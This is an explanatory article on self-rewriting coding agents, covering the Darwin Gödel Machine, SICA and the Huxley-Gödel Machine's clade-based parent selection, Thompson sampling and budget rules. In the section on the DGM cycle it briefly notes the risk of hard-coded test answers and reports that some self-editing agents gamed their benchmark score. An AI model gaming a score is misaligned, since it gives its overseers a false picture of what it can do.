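# Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine and the estimation of lineage potential

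## Self-rewriting coding agents and the Darwin Gödel Machine

A self-rewriting coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write software, including changes to its own source code. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system starts with one simple agent, which produces an edited copy of itself. The copy is tested on a set of programming problems and, if it still works, added to an archive. Any copy in the archive can become the starting point for the next edit. After 80 rounds, the best copy solved 50% of the test problems, compared with 20% for the original agent, although both used the same language model.

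Testing one copy of the agent on 60 problems cost about $350, and the whole run cost about $22,000, so the choice of which copy to edit next matters. Much of the work that followed the DGM keeps its loop but changes how that choice is made, on the suspicion that the copy with the best score may not produce the best descendants. A related line of research, whose main example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, applies a similar evolutionary search to programs other than the agent itself, including code that helps train language models.

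### From proof to testing

The name goes back to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which described a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after it has found a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code and its environment, and with a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards. A proof searcher works through pairs of a candidate program and a proof until it establishes, roughly, that switching to the new program now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone, and the machine then switches. The value of leaving the code alone includes every better rewrite that the old code might find later, so the rule is not greedy and would reject a rewrite that helps now but blocks a better one.

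The design remains theoretical. Schmidhuber pointed out that such a machine must skip any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. For an agent built on a language model, this rules out nearly every change anyone would want to make. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a seemingly useful tool for running tests. Its effect depends on the model's training and on the task, so a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. The DGM therefore replaces the proof with an experiment. It changes the agent, runs the new version on a benchmark, and checks its score. This makes self-rewriting practical, but the score measures only how well the new version performs now, whereas the proof would have compared the futures with and without the change.

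### Agents and scaffolds

A language model only turns text into text. To fix a bug in a real project, it needs surrounding code that shows it the files, runs the commands it writes and feeds the output back. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a pair consisting of the model's parameters and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Some authors call the scaffold a harness. The agent's backbone model is the model that the scaffold calls.

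A scaffold can be very small. The one in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is a loop in which the model takes one action, reads the result and gets a reminder of its remaining token budget. Its tools run shell commands and edit files. The DGM's first agent was even simpler, with a shell and an editor that could only display or overwrite entire files, so using the editor to change one line meant rewriting the whole file.

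In the DGM the backbone model's weights stay fixed, so the agent can improve only through changes to its code, which is an ordinary Python repository. Making those changes means reading the repository, understanding a requested feature and adding it without breaking the rest, which is much the same job that coding benchmarks test. The hope is that gains compound, since a better coding agent should also be better at editing coding agents. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption of their work, but it is less plausible outside coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, notes that an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not thereby get better at editing its own code.

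### One cycle of the DGM

Each version of the agent is a variant. A cycle begins by drawing a parent at random from the archive, with probabilities that favour high scores and few existing children. For a variant that has solved a fraction α of its test tasks and has n children that can still edit code, the weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and equals one half at a score of 50%. The second is a bonus for variants that the search has explored little. Each variant's selection probability is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, and a variant with a perfect score cannot be selected.

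Suppose the archive holds two variants. Variant A solves 50% of its tasks, which the sigmoid maps to 0.50, and has four working children, so its weight is 0.50 × 1/5 = 0.10. Variant B solves 40%, which maps to 0.27, and has no children, so its weight is 0.27 × 1 = 0.27. The DGM picks B about 73% of the time, although A scores higher. If neither had children, it would pick A about 65% of the time. The sigmoid is fairly steep, so a childless variant at 20% has about a tenth of the weight of one at 50%. But no weight reaches zero, so any variant short of a perfect score can still become a parent.

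A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the parent's attempted fix, and the official tests with their results. It is instructed to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not specific to the failed task, and to write it as a feature request. This step is fixed, so the agent cannot rewrite the prompt that produces its own instructions. Including the official tests in that prompt creates an obvious risk of hard-coded answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this, although Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports other cases in which agents gamed a score.

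The parent then carries out the request on its own codebase, which produces the child. Testing is done in stages to save money. In the SWE-bench experiment, each child first attempted ten tasks to show whether it could still edit code, and those that could attempted 50 more. A child that solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive got another 140. Children that could no longer edit code were discarded, and only 51.3% of the variants in that run kept the ability. The remaining children entered the archive whatever their score, each linked to its parent, so the archive forms a family tree.

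### What the benchmarks test

SWE-bench tasks come from bug reports and feature requests that programmers have already resolved. The agent gets the Python repository as it was before the change, along with the text of the original GitHub issue, and has to edit the code. It never sees the tests that grade it. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others already passed and must keep passing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that had clear descriptions and fair tests. The DGM's tasks come from these 500, which are known as SWE-bench Verified.

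SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks and costs less to run. According to SWE-bench's description, it favours self-contained bug fixes and leaves out any task whose reference solution changes more than one file or makes more than three separate edits.

Most Polyglot tasks instead require writing a solution from scratch in one file. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes the benchmark as 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The public leaderboard allows a second attempt after showing the test errors. The DGM's agents had only one attempt, so their scores are not directly comparable to the leaderboard's.

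OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the best result was 80.9%. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that frontier models from several companies could reproduce some of the official fixes or task texts from memory. Four of the tasks that OpenAI discusses as examples are among the 200 that the DGM used. These problems probably affect comparisons between models more than the DGM's result, since its first and last variants ran on the same backbone and so had memorized the same material. A better scaffold might still help a model recall more of that material, but nobody has measured how much.

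### The 2025 results

On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the DGM's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) as its backbone. OpenHands with CodeAct, the strongest open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, scored 51.0% on the same tasks with the same model. On Polyglot, where OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks, the DGM's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gap between 38.0% and 30.7% is roughly what one would expect when a search selects the agent with the highest of many noisy scores.

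The edits were sensible and fairly ordinary. Some let the editing tool show selected lines and replace a string instead of a whole file. Later variants made several attempts at a task, taking earlier attempts into account, and used another model to choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such changes are general, and their SWE-bench results support this well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped in, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent scored barely more than one percentage point above the original with either of two Claude models (33.3% against 32.0%, and 36.8% against 35.6%), which suggests that much of the Polyglot improvement came from repairs specific to o3-mini.

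*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites later searches that surpassed these numbers, reaching 56.7% and then 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, and 93.3% on Polyglot. The backbone models differ, so the figures do not show how much of the progress came from better searching.

More important for the DGM's successors, scores did not rise steadily along the line from the first agent to the best one on SWE-bench. At iterations 4 and 56 a child scored below its parent, yet the best agent descended from both of these weaker variants. Sakana AI also reports that some weak ancestors introduced features on which later breakthroughs depended, and that a search that built only on the current best agent would have discarded them. This evidence is suggestive but thin, because it rests on two dips in one lineage. A score of around 40% on 60 tasks also has a sampling error of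 about six points, so a variant that looked worse than its parent may have just had an unlucky test.

### The greedy alternative

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) presents SICA, a system from the same months. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA edits its own codebase and keeps an archive of past versions, but the version with the highest utility so far always makes the next edit. Half of that utility is the benchmark score, and the other half rewards low cost and speed. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in total, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The rise was uneven. The score was 47% at iteration 9, fell to 27% at iteration 13 and reached 53% at iteration 14.

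SICA and the DGM started from different agents and used different tasks, so their scores of 53% and 50% are weak evidence of which search is better. Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by changing one part of the DGM at a time.

| Version of the DGM | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy: always edits the best variant, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
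| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working variant | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The greedy version scored about ten points lower than the full DGM on SWE-bench and eight points lower on Polyglot. Three repeated runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap there looks larger than chance variation. Zhang and colleagues give no such figure for SWE-bench, where a run costs thousands of dollars, so the ten-point gap is less certain.

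So spreading the search over many parents seems to help. But the DGM is closer to SICA than the table suggests. Its rule weights a parent by the parent's own score and number of children, but not by how those children scored, even though their results are already in the archive. Two variants with the same score and five children each get the same weight, even if all of one's children improved on it and all of the other's got worse.

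Both systems treat a variant's own score as a sign of how well its descendants will perform. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this score is often misleading, because a high-scoring variant can have poor descendants while a weaker variant's descendants end up well ahead. The original Gödel machine would have taken those descendants into account before accepting any change, but a search that relies on testing has to estimate their performance from the part of the family tree it has grown so far.

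## Defining an agent's potential for improvement

Wang and colleagues, a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology that includes Schmidhuber, first define the problem that a self-rewriting search has to solve. The DGM, SICA and their own Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) all address this problem but choose the next step differently. The group can then define a variant's potential precisely as the expected benefit to the search of expanding it.

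### The search problem

The archive is a tree T that starts with a single variant, the initial agent a₀. At each step, the search either expands a variant to produce a child or evaluates a variant by running it on one more benchmark task. A rule called the policy (π) chooses each action based on the tree so far. When the budget runs out, the policy scores every variant and returns the one with the highest score.

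Only that final agent counts. Its utility U is the share of benchmark tasks that it solves, and the aim is to find a policy that makes the expected utility as high as possible:

J(π) = E[U(a_final)]

The expectation E averages over everything that can differ between runs, mainly the language model's edits and the test outcomes. Because the reward comes only at the end, a weak variant carries no penalty beyond the steps spent on it, and those steps are worthwhile if the final agent descends from it.

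U is a true success rate, which a search can only estimate from samples, so the policy picks the final agent by a substitute score, such as the fraction of tests that a variant has passed so far. A search may therefore produce an excellent variant but return a worse one that scored higher by chance.

A policy has to decide whether to expand or evaluate, which parent to expand, and which variant to test. SICA and the DGM largely fix the first and last of these decisions by testing each new child as soon as they create it. Wang and colleagues object that a child that has failed nine tasks in a row can keep receiving tests while an older, more promising variant gets none. The definitions below concern the choice of parent.

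### Global and clade metaproductivity

Metaproductivity is the paper's word for a variant's capacity to lead to better variants. The broader of its two measures is global metaproductivity:

GMP_π(T, a) = E[ U( argmax_{a′ ∈ T_B} Score_π(a′) ) ], with T_B drawn from p_π(· | T, a)

Here T is the current tree, a is the variant that the search is about to expand, and T_B is the tree when the search has used its budget B. The distribution p_π(· | T, a) gives the probability of each possible final tree if the search expands a now and follows the policy π afterward. In each final tree, the argmax selects the variant a′ with the highest score, and U gives its true success rate. The expectation averages these success rates over the possible trees.

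GMP is an action value, or Q-value, from reinforcement learning, the field that studies how to choose actions for long-term reward. A Q-value is the expected total reward from taking a certain action in a certain state and then following a certain policy. In the tree search, the state is the tree, the action is the choice of a, and the only reward is the utility of the final agent. The formula leaves the remaining budget implicit, but the budget matters a great deal because a line that improves slowly is worth little when two steps remain. Designing a good policy means maximizing GMP at the start, when the tree holds only a₀.

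As a measure of one variant's promise, GMP has an obvious weakness. Suppose the search expands a hopeless variant with a hundred steps to go. It loses one step and then carries on with better variants, so the hopeless variant's GMP is almost as high as that of the best variant in the tree. Wang and colleagues call the measure too broad and hard to estimate. They also point out that the original Gödel machine, when it considers a rewrite, takes into account only the current program and its successors. Their second measure, clade metaproductivity (CMP), therefore looks only at a variant's own line:

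CMP_π(T, a) = E[ U( argmax_{a′ ∈ C(T_B, a)} Score_π(a′) ) ]

The only change is to replace the whole tree with C(T_B, a), the clade of variant a in the final tree, which contains a and all its descendants. If the final scoring is perfect, so that Score_π equals U, the formula reduces to the expected success rate of the best member of the clade. In that case, CMP is never lower than the variant's own success rate, and a variant with nine useless descendants and one excellent one still has a high CMP.

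In a hypothetical example, the initial agent has two children. Variant A solves 50% of the tasks, and its best descendant will solve 53%. Variant B solves 40%, but its best descendant will solve 65%. The example treats these outcomes as certain for now.

| | Current success rate | CMP |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 50% | 53% |
| Variant B | 40% | 65% |

A search guided by current scores would choose A, while one guided by CMP would choose B. SICA would always edit A. The DGM gives a bonus to variants with few children, so it would eventually select B, but that bonus doesn't depend on B's prospects.

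CMP is an average over possible futures, so the chance that a variant's line fails to improve lowers its CMP. If B's line had only an even chance of reaching 65% and otherwise stayed at 40%, its CMP would be 52.5%, slightly below A's.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 1 of the paper states that access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that returns the exact CMP of any variant, is sufficient to implement the Gödel machine. The theorem applies only to a simplified version of Schmidhuber's setting. Wang and colleagues list four assumptions in the main text and two more, on the axioms and the budget, in the appendix.

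| Assumption | Schmidhuber's machine | Searches such as the HGM |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final agent's utility counts | Typically collects reward throughout its life | Holds |
| Trials are repeatable: an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when the test runs or on what happened before | Has a single life without resets | Roughly holds, because the test environment resets between trials |
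| Proofs use no budget | Proof search takes up part of the machine's life | Tests take the place of proofs and cost money |
| Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of budget | Costs vary | Costs vary |
| The axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the utility function | Some real improvements have no proof | Fails, because the search has only test results |
| The budget is finite and known | The machine's lifetime may be unknown | Holds |

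The theorem's assumptions about the budget differ greatly from practice. The appendix removes evaluation from the list of actions and counts only modifications against the budget, because a prover that already has the utility function doesn't need tests. In the HGM's main comparison with the DGM and SICA, however, the budget was a number of test runs.

The requirement of complete axioms also removes the main reason why the original machine might turn down a good rewrite. In October 2025 Wang and colleagues required only that the prover have full knowledge of the utility function, and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 adds completeness. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out completeness for any consistent formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms can be listed mechanically. The assumption is less strange for a finite problem, since exhaustive computation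 could in principle settle any question about a limited number of rewrites and time-limited tests.

### How the proof works

The proof treats the Gödel machine as solving a small decision problem. At each step, the machine has a current parent, that parent's newest child, and b units of budget. It can accept the child, which then becomes the parent, or reject it and keep the current parent. The chosen agent then modifies itself once, which produces the next child and uses one unit of budget. When b reaches zero, the machine returns either the last parent or the last child. Wang and colleagues formulate this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under incomplete information, because the machine observes only the two agents and the budget at each step. It can, however, remember earlier observations.

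They then embed this problem in a larger one, in which an action can select any variant in the tree as the next parent. Every accept-or-reject policy is also a policy in the larger problem that always selects the current parent or the current child, so they can define CMP for the Gödel machine's choices.

The machine's final scoring is defined to give 1 to the agent it returns and 0 to all others, and the agent it returns is either the last parent or the last child. Both belong to the clade of whichever agent the machine chose earlier, because the machine cannot go back to an agent outside that clade. Searching the whole clade for the highest score therefore gives the same result as comparing the last two agents. The CMP formula then reduces to the expected utility of the final agent after choosing a and following π from then on, which is the Q-value of choosing a.

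The oracle supplies the Q-values of accepting and rejecting. The machine picks the action with the higher value and keeps the parent if the two are equal, as the original machine would, but it relies on the oracle's answer instead of a proof. Wang and colleagues argue that a machine is optimal if it always picks the action with the highest value under its own policy. They cite the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of a state is the value of its best action when all later choices are also the best ones.

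### Limits of the theorem

A variant's potential, CMP_π, depends on the policy π that the search follows after choosing it, so it is not a fixed property of the variant's code. Suppose that variant B scores 40%, its children all score 35%, and its grandchildren reach 65%. If the policy would accept one of B's weaker children, B's CMP is 65%. If the policy accepts a child only when it scores higher than its parent, the search never produces the grandchildren, and B's CMP is 40%. For the same reason, a CMP measured in one search may be wrong for another search with a different policy or budget.

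The appeal to Bellman is sound if the policy in the oracle's formula is the same policy that results from following the oracle. No single change of action can improve such a policy, so it is optimal, and the oracle's values are the optimal values. The argument can fail with an oracle for any other policy. In the example, a perfect oracle for the impatient policy returns 53% for A and 40% for B. A machine that follows this oracle rejects B and ends at 53%, although it could have reached 65%. Following the oracle still does at least as well as the impatient policy, and recalculating the values under the improved policy would raise B's value to 65%.

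The proof avoids this by defining the Gödel machine as an optimal policy for the accept-or-reject problem. With that definition the theorem is correct, but it is close to the general fact that anyone who knows the exact optimal value of every action in a decision problem can act optimally. Wang and colleagues describe the proof as "a simple observation". The definition also assumes more than Schmidhuber proved. He showed only that, given the machine's axioms and its first proof searcher, making a rewrite is better than waiting for an alternative, not that the machine finds the best possible sequence of rewrites.

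A more serious gap between the theorem and the HGM concerns returning to earlier variants. The proof equates CMP with a Q-value by assuming that the machine cannot go back, but the HGM can choose any variant in its tree at any time. Clades in a tree also overlap. The initial agent's clade is the entire tree, so its CMP includes everything the search will find.

A small example shows what can go wrong. The search has two expansions left, and its final scoring is perfect. The initial agent solves 20% of the tasks and can now produce only broken children. Agent A solves 50%, and expanding it always produces a child that solves 53%. Agent B solves 40%, and expanding it produces a child that solves 65% half the time and a broken one otherwise. After the first expansion, the policy expands B if it has not already done so, and A otherwise.

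| Variant expanded first | CMP | GMP |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Variant A | 53% | 59% |
| Variant B | 52.5% | 59% |

The initial agent has the highest CMP, but expanding it is the worst choice because it wastes one of the two remaining steps. Its CMP is 57.5% because B has an even chance of reaching 65%, and if B fails, A still provides 50%. GMP correctly ranks the initial agent last. It gives A and B equal values because the search will expand both, whichever comes first. So in a search over the whole tree, choosing the variant with the highest exact CMP can be a mistake. GMP would guarantee good choices, but Wang and colleagues set it aside as too hard to estimate. They remark in their appendix that the result can be adapted to the larger problem. The example shows that this does not hold for policies that choose freely, though it does hold for those that keep to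 the current parent and child.

The theorem also covers only exact values. If every estimate of an optimal Q-value were within ε of the truth, a single choice could lower expected utility by up to 2ε, and b choices by up to 2bε. With errors of five percentage points and ten choices left, the loss could reach 100 points, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Wang and colleagues offer no bound of this kind. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) surveys self-improving systems and classes CMP among the statistical approximations that have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs, which seems a fair description of how the HGM uses it. The HGM's estimator pools test results across a clade rather than looking for the clade's best member. This makes it less likely to overrate the initial agent in the way the example does, but it also means that the estimator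 does not target quite the same quantity as the theorem.

The theorem gives a reason to consider descendants when choosing a parent, and it shows what an ideal choice would require. Experiments are needed to determine whether an estimate built from a few hundred noisy tests comes close enough to be useful.

### Clades, evolvability and the success-story algorithm

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Mammals form a clade, and primates form a smaller clade within it. Wang and colleagues take the term from a 1957 article by the biologist Julian Huxley, after whom they named their system, although today's strict definition owes more to Willi Hennig. Biologists use clades to classify organisms by ancestry, and belonging to a clade does not indicate how well an organism or its descendants will do.

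The closer biological parallel to CMP is evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful new forms. Wang and colleagues cite work on it by Richard Dawkins and by Jesse Hendrikse and colleagues. A new way of building a body may do little for the first animal that has it but make many later adaptations possible. Similarly, a modest change to a coding agent may matter mainly for the later edits it makes possible. Natural selection cannot plan for these benefits, and a lineage's evolvability is visible only after its descendants appear. A search has to estimate which variant to expand before those descendants exist.

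Schmidhuber worked on a practical version of the problem well before the Gödel machine. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) studies a learner that changes its own policy, including the part that makes the changes, during a single life that it cannot restart. Before each change, the learner saves the information needed to restore the old policy. At certain checkpoints, the success-story algorithm compares the average reward per unit of time since the most recent surviving change with the average since the surviving change before it, or since the start of life if there is no earlier one. If the first average is not higher, the algorithm undoes the most recent change and repeats the comparison for the one before.

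Suppose that the learner has collected 50 units of reward by time 100, which is 0.5 per time step. It changed its policy at time 40, when it had 14 units, and again at time 80, when it had 40. Since the first change it has earned 36 units in 60 steps, or 0.6 per step. Since the second it has earned 10 units in 20 steps, or 0.5 per step. The algorithm undoes the second change, because 0.5 is lower than 0.6, and keeps the first, because 0.6 is higher than the lifetime average of 0.5. After each such check, the surviving changes satisfy

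R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

where R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times that mark the surviving changes, from the earliest to the latest.

An early change gets credit for all the reward that comes after it, including reward that later changes made possible. A change that lowers reward at first can therefore survive if the changes built on it raise reward enough before the next checkpoint. If the benefit arrives later, the algorithm discards a useful change. To deal with such delays, the learner's modifiable policy can control when the checkpoints happen. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, writes that the method learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. In the 1997 paper, Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot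 guarantee the learner will find the best policy or say in general how fast it will improve.

The success-story algorithm and CMP both value a self-modification partly by the results of later modifications that build on it. The algorithm uses the reward that has already followed a change, while CMP is a forecast. The learner that used the success-story algorithm also had only one stretch of experience from which to judge each change, because it ran without ever restarting. A search with an archive can test the same variant on many tasks and expand it several times, so it can gather far more evidence about each lineage if it has the resources to run the tests.

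## How the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates potential and spends its budget

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) has no oracle for CMP, so it estimates a variant's potential from the tests that the variant and its descendants have already taken. It also spends its budget in smaller steps than the DGM does, because it decides after every single test whether to create another variant or to test an existing one. Wang and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1 of their paper:

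1. Start a tree with the initial agent and set all counts of passed and failed tests to zero.
2. If the tree is still small for the number of tests run so far, choose a parent according to the results of its clade. The parent edits its own code, which adds an untested child to the tree.
3. Otherwise, choose a variant according to its own results and run it on one task that it has not yet attempted. Add the result to the variant's own counts and to the clade counts of the variant and all its ancestors.
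4. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the variant with the highest cautious estimate of its own success rate.

Each variant therefore has two sets of counts, its clade's and its own. The HGM uses the clade's counts only to choose parents. It uses the variant's own counts to decide how often to test the variant and whether to return it when the search ends.

### The clade estimate

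For a variant a, the estimate is the pass rate of its whole clade in the current tree:

estimated CMP(a) = passed tests in the clade of a / all tests in the clade of a

Suppose that the initial agent has two children, A and B, that each of them has two children of its own, and that every agent has attempted ten tasks. A passed 6 and its children passed 3 and 2, so A's clade succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts, or 37%. B passed 4 and its children passed 7 and 8, so B's clade succeeded in 19 of 30, or 63%. The estimate therefore ranks B well above A, even though A itself passed more tasks than B.

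Pooling takes descendants into account and also gives the estimate more test results than a single variant could supply. If the true pass rate is about 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten tests and 9 with thirty.

### Choosing a parent

The HGM does not simply expand the variant with the highest estimate, because a clade with few tests may look bad by chance and would then never get another try. It uses Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933, which draws a random value for each variant and picks the variant with the highest draw. The values come from Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a success rate. After s passes and f failures, the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) has a density proportional to

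x^s × (1 − x)^f

for each possible success rate x between 0 and 1. It shows how plausible each rate is, given the results, if every rate seemed equally plausible before the first test. Its mean is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), and it gets narrower as results accumulate.

A's clade has 11 passes and 19 failures, so its distribution is Beta(12, 20), with a mean of 37.5%. The distribution for B's clade is Beta(20, 12), with a mean of 62.5%. Both have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If these were the only two candidates, B would have the higher draw about 98% of the time.

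However, the HGM draws a value for every variant in the tree, so A and B also compete with their own children and with the initial agent.

| Variant | Own tests passed | Clade tests passed | Distribution | Chance of becoming the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 3 of 10 | 33 of 70 | Beta(34, 38) | under 1% |
| A | 6 of 10 | 11 of 30 | Beta(12, 20) | under 1% |
| A's first child | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Beta(4, 8) | under 1% |
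| A's second child | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Beta(3, 9) | under 1% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 19 of 30 | Beta(20, 12) | about 10% |
| B's first child | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Beta(8, 4) | about 30% |
| B's second child | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Beta(9, 3) | about 60% |

If the HGM drew from each variant's own counts instead, A would have about an 11% chance of being the next parent and B about 1%. Pooling therefore roughly swaps their chances, as Wang and colleagues intend. But about nine times out of ten the next parent is one of B's two children, which have no descendants yet, so the choice in this tree still depends mostly on ordinary benchmark scores.

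Related searches provide some evidence that Thompson sampling itself is a good choice. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports experiments with agents that search for better machine-learning code. When Thompson sampling replaced a random choice among sibling programs, the number of null runs fell by more than half, with almost no loss of peak performance. In MLEvolve, one of the agents, the new rule won five of nine competitions and tied a sixth. The new rule also backtracked out of branches that kept failing, so Thompson sampling may not account for all of the improvement.

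### Sharpening the draws

Trying weak-looking variants makes more sense early in a search than near the end, when little time remains to benefit if one turns out to be good. The HGM therefore multiplies both parameters of every Beta distribution by τ = B/b, where B is the total budget and b is the remaining budget. This factor is 1 at the start, 2 when half the budget remains and 4 when a quarter remains.

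A factor of 4 changes A's distribution from Beta(12, 20) to Beta(48, 80), and B's from Beta(20, 12) to Beta(80, 48). The means stay at 37.5% and 62.5%, but the standard deviations fall from about 8 percentage points to about 4. A's chance of drawing a higher value than B drops from about 2% to less than 1 in 10,000. Among all seven variants, the chance that B's second child becomes the next parent rises from about 60% to about 80%.

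*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* proves that the factor never changes the mean of a draw. But the sharpened distributions are narrower than the test results justify. Beta(48, 80) is the distribution that 47 passes and 79 failures would give, but A's clade has taken only 30 tests. The HGM uses these narrower distributions to make its choices less random as the budget runs out.

*Beyond the Node* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) uses the same factor in a search for programs that solve routing and packing problems. Removing it made tours 6.7% longer on 50-city travelling-salesman problems, but worsened results by only 0.4% on knapsack problems, where a program chooses items to fit a weight limit. These are averages of three runs, and the programs are much simpler than coding agents, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the HGM.

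### Choosing what to test

When the HGM runs a test, it again uses Thompson sampling with the same sharpening factor, but each variant's distribution comes from its own results. A's distribution is Beta(7, 5) and B's is Beta(5, 7). If they were the only candidates, A would get the next test about 80% of the time, even though B is far more likely to be the next parent. This is reasonable because A is the better agent and the search might still return it.

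A variant that has failed several tasks gets few further tests, but it is never excluded. Each step of the HGM tests only one variant on one task, so a bad new variant uses a few tests instead of the ten to sixty it would use in the DGM.

An untested variant starts with Beta(1, 1), which makes every success rate equally likely and has a mean of 50%. If tested variants pass only 20% or 30% of a benchmark's tasks, the untested variant has a higher mean than all of them, and the search soon tests it. If the leaders pass 70% or 80%, its mean is lower than theirs, and late in the search it may have to wait. In the example, an untested variant has a 25% chance of drawing a higher value than B's second child. With a sharpening factor of 4, its distribution becomes Beta(4, 4) and the chance falls to about 8%, because sharpening gives more weight to the assumed 50% even though the variant still has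 no results.

### When to create a new variant

Each new variant is another chance of finding something better, but it also leaves fewer tests for the others. In the main experiments the budget counts only tests, so creating variants costs nothing and the HGM needs some other limit. It expands the tree only when

N^α ≥ |T|

where N is the number of tests run so far on all variants together, |T| is the number of variants in the tree, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues use α = 0.6 in all their experiments. After 800 tests, N^0.6 is about 55, so a budget of 800 evaluations permits about 55 variants.

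| Tests so far | N^0.6 | Average tests per variant at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.8 | 6 |
| 200 | 24.0 | 8 |
| 400 | 36.4 | 11 |
| 800 | 55.2 | 14 |
| 8,000 | 219.7 | 36 |

Raising the budget tenfold, from 800 to 8,000 tests, makes the tree four times as large and allows two and a half times as many tests per variant. The rule permits a new variant every few tests near the start of a run, but only one in about 24 near the 800th test. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 expansions in HGM runs with 200 evaluations, which matches an exponent of 0.6.

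Wang and colleagues use a benchmark subset of 60 tasks. Testing every variant on all of them would use up 800 evaluations after 13 variants. The HGM covers four times as many variants but has much less data on each. The worked example overstates the data per variant, because it gives 70 tests to seven variants. The actual rule would have added an eighth variant after 26 tests, when the average variant had taken fewer than four.

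The rule applies unchanged through the end of the search. With a budget of 800 tests, it allows the last new variant after 796, which leaves at most four tests for it. Even if the variant passes all four, it will rarely have enough evidence for the search to return it as the final agent.

### Choosing the final agent

The HGM returns the best-belief agent, which is the variant with the highest value at a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + passes, 1 + failures). This distribution uses only the variant's own results, without sharpening. Choosing the variant with the highest observed pass rate would be risky, because among 55 variants a few will have been lucky. Wang and colleagues set the percentile parameter to ε = 1, which makes sense only as the first percentile. The Beta distribution then gives a 99% probability that a variant's true success rate is higher than the value used to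 rank it.

B's second child passed 8 of 10 tests (80%) and has a first percentile of 43%. A variant that passed 30 of 40 (75%) has a first percentile of about 57%, so the HGM would return that variant instead, despite its lower pass rate. A new variant that passed all four of its tests has a first percentile of only 40%.

This rule favors agents that are both skilled and thoroughly tested, which suits the HGM because it keeps testing strong variants. A good agent that appears early enough will usually build up the evidence it needs, but a better one that appears late may not.

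### Running many steps at once

Wang and colleagues allow each agent up to an hour per test in their main comparison, so running 800 tests one after another could take more than a month. All their experiments therefore use an asynchronous version, HGM Async, which runs one step of the loop on each available processor. When a step ends, the processor immediately starts another using the latest counts. HGM Async also counts unfinished steps when choosing whether to expand or evaluate, because otherwise several processors might all create the same permitted variant.

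Running the search in parallel would disturb it at the start, because the first tests would go mostly to the children that finished early, before the others existed. Wang and colleagues avoid this by expanding the initial agent five times in parallel before the normal loop begins.

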